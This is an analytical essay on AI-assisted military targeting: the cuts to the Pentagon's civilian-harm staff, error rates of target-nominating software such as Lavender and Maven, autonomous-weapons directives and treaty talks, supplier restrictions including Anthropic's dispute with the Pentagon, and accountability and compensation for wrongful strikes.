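The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan of August 2022 tried to make checking targets part of the military's routine. It followed press reports of botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, and contained 133 actions under 11 objectives. Commands were to employ specialists to study where civilians lived and worked. In *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026), the reporter Tom Bowman describes these experts watching who goes in and out of a building to tell a military headquarters from a school. "Red teams" were to argue against a proposed identification before a strike, and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to train staff and collect lessons.

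By February 2025, before the cuts began, the department had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four, according to DoD OIG. The department had struggled to hire qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide who was responsible for each action.

| | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists across the department | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
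| Center of Excellence | About 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 |
| Shared database of civilian harm | First use planned for October 2025 | Project ended |

The staff totals and the figure of 16 come from Defense One. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) puts Central Command's team at ten before the cuts and one afterwards. The whole effort had cost an estimated $80 million a year.

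Hegseth made the cuts after asking the military's senior commanders to choose between losing 65% of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington and ending the program. Nine chose the staff cut and two rejected all three options, Defense One reports. Central Command warned that scaling back would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". The commanders' support for the program is more convincing because the specialists could delay their strikes, though officials defending their own staff have a reason to exaggerate. The Army's civilian leadership, however, called the program redundant.

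It is difficult to tell how many deaths the cuts caused. The Pentagon has accepted that its spring 2025 campaign against Yemen's Houthi movement killed 153 civilians, 148 of them in strikes on a port and a detention facility. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) counts at least 224. But some of the specialists were still in their jobs then, and the center was still advising Central Command's assessment team. By the time of the Minab strike, Central Command had one specialist. The missing staff's job was to check how people used a building, though nobody has established that a full team would have reviewed that target.

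The remaining staff have turned partly to software. The Department of War describes a map layer for the Maven Smart System that shows commanders where civilians are. It also says an AI assistant cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97% in an exercise, but it gives no error rate for the faster check.

The law still requires the Pentagon to run the center and follow a policy on civilian casualties. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the center. DoD OIG warned that the Pentagon might not comply with its own policy, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that it needed a plan to ensure compliance. Army Times (2026) reported that one member of Congress told officials, "You are in violation of the law right now."

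In April 2026 the under secretary proposed a partial revival, with 70 full-time staff and the center moved from the Army to the Joint Staff. Hegseth had not approved it by 31 August, according to Fadel and Bowman. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, held by a group it had helped to found.

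### What strict rules cost

Strict rules do let insurgents escape, as their critics say. In the imaginary region, moving from the middle threshold to the high one keeps 8,910 civilians off the list but also misses 3,000 more insurgents, some of whom will go on to kill soldiers or villagers. If the force attacked everyone on its list, each of those 3,000 would have to kill about three people before the stricter setting led to more deaths than it prevented. With *k* = 9, a force should stop tightening its threshold once the next step would spare more than nine insurgents for each civilian spared.

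Insurgents can also exploit restraint by staying in family homes. That is a reason to watch them until they leave, but a force can't do so everywhere, and some insurgents will attack first. The studies of drone strikes in Pakistan suggest that killing militants can reduce attacks, so missing a chance to strike may allow more of them.

Mistaken strikes can also endanger soldiers. In Iraq, attacks on Coalition forces rose after those forces killed civilians, and residents passed on fewer tips. A rule that lets soldiers fire with less certainty may save some of them in one firefight, but some of those same soldiers may die in later attacks that nobody will attribute to the rule. Restraint can make up for the added risk to soldiers if it brings in information that helps them identify insurgents correctly.

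The case for a strict standard of certainty is strongest for planned strikes on people whom software or analysts have labelled as members of an armed group. The target is usually not attacking anyone, the force can often wait, and the label is the weakest part of the evidence. The case is weaker for troops under fire, who can see where the shots come from and may die while someone checks. McChrystal's 2009 directive made roughly this distinction by restricting strikes on homes but letting troops call for them when they had no other way to survive.

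## Limits on the systems: directives, treaty talks and suppliers' terms

Rules of engagement govern particular attacks. Other limits apply earlier, when a government decides whether to field a system, when states negotiate over which technologies to allow, or when a company decides how customers may use its product. Most of these limits were written for autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a further human decision. Lavender and Maven nominate targets for people to approve, so many of the limits do not apply to them.

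### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its first version, from 2012, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define what is appropriate. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

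Most new autonomous weapons need approval from a group of senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The officials must see evidence of realistic testing, and changes to the software require further tests. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The people who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

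Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. This category includes weapons whose software finds possible targets, ranks them and points them out to the operator. The directive's main controls apply even less to a stand-alone program such as the Maven Smart System, because the directive covers weapon systems and the program does not fire anything.

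Suppose a program wrongly flags a farmer as an insurgent. The directive requires senior officials to have reviewed the system beforehand if a drone then attacks him automatically, but not if an officer approves the strike after looking at the screen for 20 seconds. The program is equally likely to be wrong in both cases. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI do cover recommendation software and call for it to be reliable and traceable, but they don't set a maximum error rate.

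CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Such a category is hard to limit, because a map or translation program can also influence a strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes closer oversight for any system that both depends on machine learning that brings risks such as misidentifying targets in unfamiliar places and contributes to decisions or advice about lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it.

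Lavender would meet both conditions, but the 1980s database that mislabelled the school in Minab would not, because it did not use machine learning. A rule meant to prevent mislabelling would have to cover both systems.

The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defense secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the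 existing definitions, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

Congress gets little information about any of this. A provision summarised in AGORA, a database of AI laws and bills, requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive, with the reason and expected duration. Systems that don't require the senior review need no waiver, so the provision would not alert Congress to a program like Lavender. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

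### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol is broader in one respect, because it applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A state that develops or acquires one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Software that nominates targets is hard to call a weapon, but it can change how a force fights. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* takes this view and says that states should review decision-support systems that affect how forces use weapons.

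The duty is weak in practice. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, although the American military reviews weapons under its own rules. Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its reviews, and no outside body checks them. The article also doesn't forbid a system just because the system makes mistakes. A lawyer could approve a program that ranks people by their phone records, assuming that analysts would investigate each name, and the military could keep using it after the analysts stopped.

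A useful review would have to specify what the software may be used for, where, and at what threshold, because each affects the precision of the list. Under such a review, the Israeli army would have needed new approval each time it lowered Lavender's threshold below the approved level. The lawyers would also need evidence of how often the labels were wrong, which is hard to obtain.

### Testing without an answer key

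Engineers can test a tank detector on photographs whose contents they know, but they rarely have comparable test data for a list of suspected insurgents, because the software is meant to find people whose status is uncertain. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that forces are fielding AI before anyone can test it reliably, and that the battlefield has become the testing ground. It is still possible to learn something about the error rate before anyone attacks.

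One is to assemble people whose civilian status is well established, such as hospital staff and drivers for aid agencies, and count how many the software flags. If it flags none of *n* randomly chosen civilians, the true false positive rate is probably below a simple limit, with 95% confidence:

upper limit ≈ 3/n

If a system flagged none of 3,000 civilians in a test, the result would therefore support a rate of wrongful flags below 0.1%. In the imaginary region of a million adults, a rate of 0.1% still put 990 civilians on the list. Supporting a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 civilians with none flagged. The civilians testers can vouch for are also unlikely to be typical. Aid agencies keep records of their drivers, but there may be nobody to vouch for a trader who crosses an insurgent district every week.

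Testers can also investigate a random sample of the people the software has flagged, using evidence that the software did not have. Some cases will remain unresolved, and the measured precision depends on how the testers count them. Suppose they investigate 400 people and find 200 fighters, 80 civilians and 120 people whose status they cannot determine. Precision is then somewhere between 50% and 80%, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the unresolved cases would give 71%, and counting them all as fighters would give 80%. A cautious force would use the lower limit of 50% when deciding whether the system was good enough.

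The investigators will make mistakes too. If they recognise every real fighter but also wrongly confirm a share *h* of the civilians in the sample, the true precision is

precision = (share confirmed − h) / (1 − h)

Israeli staff reportedly confirmed 90% of a sample of Lavender's names. If they had wrongly accepted half of the civilians in the sample, for instance because they relied on the same phone records as the system, Lavender's true accuracy would have been (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 80%. Its list of 37,000 names would then have included 7,400 mistakes, twice as many as the reported figure implies. Hiding known civilians in the sample would show roughly how often staff wrongly accept them.

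Missed insurgents are harder to count. At the middle threshold in the imaginary region, only 1,000 of the 981,100 people the software did not flag were insurgents, so a full investigation of 1,000 unflagged people would find about one. A force that cares mainly about wrongful attacks can accept this uncertainty, but it could not honestly claim to know what share of insurgents the system catches.

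A slower method is to run the software without acting on its output, store the scores, and later compare them with captured membership records or with what investigators learn about detainees. The force would have to avoid attacking the people it had scored, because it usually learns little more about someone it has killed.

Test results also go out of date as people change their habits, and the ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a war begins. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how engineers keep adjusting a system until it does well where they test it, and make it worse elsewhere. A good result is therefore evidence about one version of the software in one population at one time. A bad result is more informative, because a system that flags hospital drivers as insurgents in a calm trial is unlikely to do better during a bombing campaign. Simmons-Edler and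 colleagues also note that no binding standard governs how states validate military AI.

### A week of talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, as Dorsey, Bo and colleagues note. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for a binding agreement by 2026.

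At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating new rules. In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, gives the number of supporters halfway through the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the drafts changed. It appeared in the newsletter of Lex International, which also campaigns for a treaty.

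| Stage | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or alternatively "consider and formulate", a protocol or some other instrument |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
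| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia reportedly refused to accept the word "negotiate", and its chief delegate said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations. The final text leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that some would view it more negatively, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

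ABC News reports that Russia and the United States want fewer limits on developing autonomous weapons. Their diplomats have also argued that the law of war already covers every weapon, that a treaty would be premature while states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, and that more precise weapons could spare civilians. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* confirms that international forums have not agreed on a definition. A treaty would also be hard to verify, because inspectors can count missiles but can't easily tell whether a drone's software requires a human decision.

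The argument from existing law has some force, because an officer reading a computer's list must already do everything feasible to verify a target, and a new treaty would not make careless armies take more care. But existing law doesn't settle how reliable a label must be or how long someone must spend checking it, and armies have set their own standards. The disagreement over a definition is also a reason to negotiate one.

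Even the most ambitious treaty draft would probably not have restricted Lavender. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects a user can't predict, explain or understand. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on time and area, and where no civilians are present. Those rules would bar a machine from deciding on its own to attack a suspected insurgent. The ICRC asks that the output of software that advises a person inform human legal judgement without replacing it. It also sees potential benefits in such software, such as bringing together public information about where civilians are.

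Human Rights Watch goes furthest, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states can ensure that the systems are reliable, predictable, explainable and under meaningful human control. The moratorium would cover Lavender, but its effect on Maven is less clear when an analyst confirms a detection using another source. It would also return forces to manual methods whose error rates nobody has published. Even without a moratorium, Human Rights Watch argues, a force that chooses a faster method of attack cannot legally use lack of time as an excuse for skipping precautions.

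### Wider agreements without binding force

The international texts that cover recommendation software are not binding, so they do not oblige armies to change how they select targets. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on military AI in general and asked states for their views. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarises the replies. A later resolution, 80/58, led to informal discussions in Geneva in June 2026.

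The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, but not Russia or China. It covers military AI beyond weapons and calls for legal reviews, testing throughout a system's life, and training that helps users resist automation bias. A force that followed it closely would avoid several of the failures that Lavender's users described. But endorsing states report to nobody and face no penalty for ignoring it. Human Rights Watch objects that such declarations use "responsibility" abstractly and can obscure existing legal duties.

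In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains that agreement. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The difference in wording matters for targeting lists because an officer who approves names at 20 seconds each is involved in the decision but has little control over it if he lacks the time and evidence to reject a wrong name.

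The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed binding law on AI, does not apply to systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that also sells such a system to police forces must comply with the Act for that civilian use. The Act's preamble explains that member states are responsible for their own security, and that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The Geneva talks were the main attempt to add detailed rules to international law.

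### What suppliers will allow

Armies buy much of their AI from companies that can refuse to sell it or attach conditions to its use. The first major test came in 2018, when Google's role in Project Maven became known. The company said its software flagged images for human review and was for "non-offensive uses only". Thousands of employees signed a letter calling on Google to leave the business of war, and did not accept that human review separated their work from the strikes that might follow.

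Google let the contract expire in 2019 and pledged not to build AI for weapons. The project grew under Palantir, so Google's exit changed who built the software but did not permanently limit its use. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, saying that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported the month before that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision would not harm the military's operations, and The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had already moved the data.

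Microsoft's terms affected targeting indirectly, through the data that might be used for it. Enforcement depended on journalists because the company did not read its customer's files. It checked the journalists' allegations against its own business records.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about what future contracts would allow. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable to attack people without human oversight, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with personal data. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either use Anthropic had ruled out, but that a private company should not be able to veto lawful military decisions.

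On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon.

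Anthropic challenged the measures in court. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked them, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Both rulings were provisional, and the dispute was unresolved when the Congressional Research Service updated its account on 21 April.

The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments should decide how their forces fight, because they answer to voters. An army also takes a risk when it depends on a company that may withdraw its product in wartime, but a government can deal with that risk by buying from someone else. Anthropic's supporters objected that the designation went further by threatening the company's business with others. Democratic control also works poorly when legislators know little about how the software is used.

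Neither of Anthropic's two conditions covered software that recommends foreign targets to a human officer. Human Rights Watch cites reports that American forces used Claude inside the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons, in a campaign that began the day after Trump's order. A supplier also can't enforce conditions on uses it can't see. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on the Minab school, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

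### Who answers for a wrong label

Suppose analysts include rescue workers in the training data for a program that looks for fighters. The developers build the program as ordered, a commander lowers its threshold, and an officer approves a rescue worker's name after a glance. An aircraft then bombs the man's house and kills him. Each of them contributed to his death, and each can blame someone else.

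The state is the easiest to hold responsible in principle. International law attributes the acts of armed forces to their state, so nobody has to prove which officer or program made the mistake. The state owes reparation if the attack broke the law of war, for instance because the force did not do everything feasible to verify the target. But it is difficult to find a court to hear the claim, because foreign courts usually grant states immunity for the acts of their armed forces, and individuals can't bring cases before the International Court of Justice.

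The commander is the most obvious person to charge with a crime. The ICRC insists that people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks remain accountable for judging whether they are lawful, whatever tools they use. But the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so a commander who sincerely believed the target was a fighter has a defence, even if that belief came from an inaccurate target list. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but not if the subordinates made the same honest mistake.

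Software adds a new difficulty, because a commander may know how many mistakes to expect without knowing which targets are the mistakes. If each name is 90% likely to be correct and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of ten strikes is aimed at a civilian is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. For 100 strikes it is more than 99.99%. A prosecutor could argue that a commander who approved all 100 knew that civilians would be among the targets. The defence would reply that the law judges each attack separately, that each man was probably a fighter, and that every army knows it will make some mistakes. That defence is stronger if the force investigated each name than if it chose not to look at evidence it already had.

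Analysts and reviewers are more likely to be disciplined than prosecuted for a war crime. A charge such as dereliction of duty requires only a careless failure to do one's job. It is easier to justify against an officer who ignored a warning than against one whose superiors allowed 20 seconds for each decision.

Developers are the furthest from the attack, although they may know the most about the software's errors. The International Criminal Court's statute punishes people who assist a crime for the purpose of facilitating it, and an engineer working on a classifier would rarely have that purpose. American law also protects many military contractors that followed the government's specifications. The case for liability would be stronger if a company had concealed test results from its customer. Human Rights Watch wants states to acknowledge that the design of these systems and how companies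 license them make accountability harder.

A force could reduce the problem by requiring a named officer to sign for each decision that affects the error rate, including the definition of an insurgent in the training data and the choice of threshold. Investigators could then start with the officers who signed for those decisions, not just the last person to operate the system.

### Disclosure, investigation and compensation

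No treaty specifically requires a force to disclose that software helped choose a target. Human Rights Watch calls for immediate transparency about how militaries use AI and how it affects civilians. Almost every modern strike involves some software, so investigators would need to know more than whether AI was used. They would need the software's version and threshold, the score and the data behind it, and a record of what the reviewer saw and for how long. In the case of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, the student killed in Iraq in 2024, Central Command could not even establish whether AI had been involved.

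States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, but mistakenly labelling a civilian as an insurgent does not necessarily suggest a crime. Many inquiries therefore examine only whether civilians died, not how they became targets. The results may also remain secret, as with the American inquiry into Minab. France did not open an investigation into Bounti.

Compensation is mostly voluntary. The First Additional Protocol makes a warring party liable for its violations but doesn't give victims a court where they can bring claims. The US Foreign Claims Act excludes damage from combat, and Israeli law exempts the state from liability for acts of war. In 2019 Congress passed a law that let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on payments to civilians harmed by its operations, without admitting fault. To make such a payment, the military must accept that the victim was a civilian.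 If it has recorded a dead man as an insurgent, his family must challenge that label without seeing the intelligence behind it.
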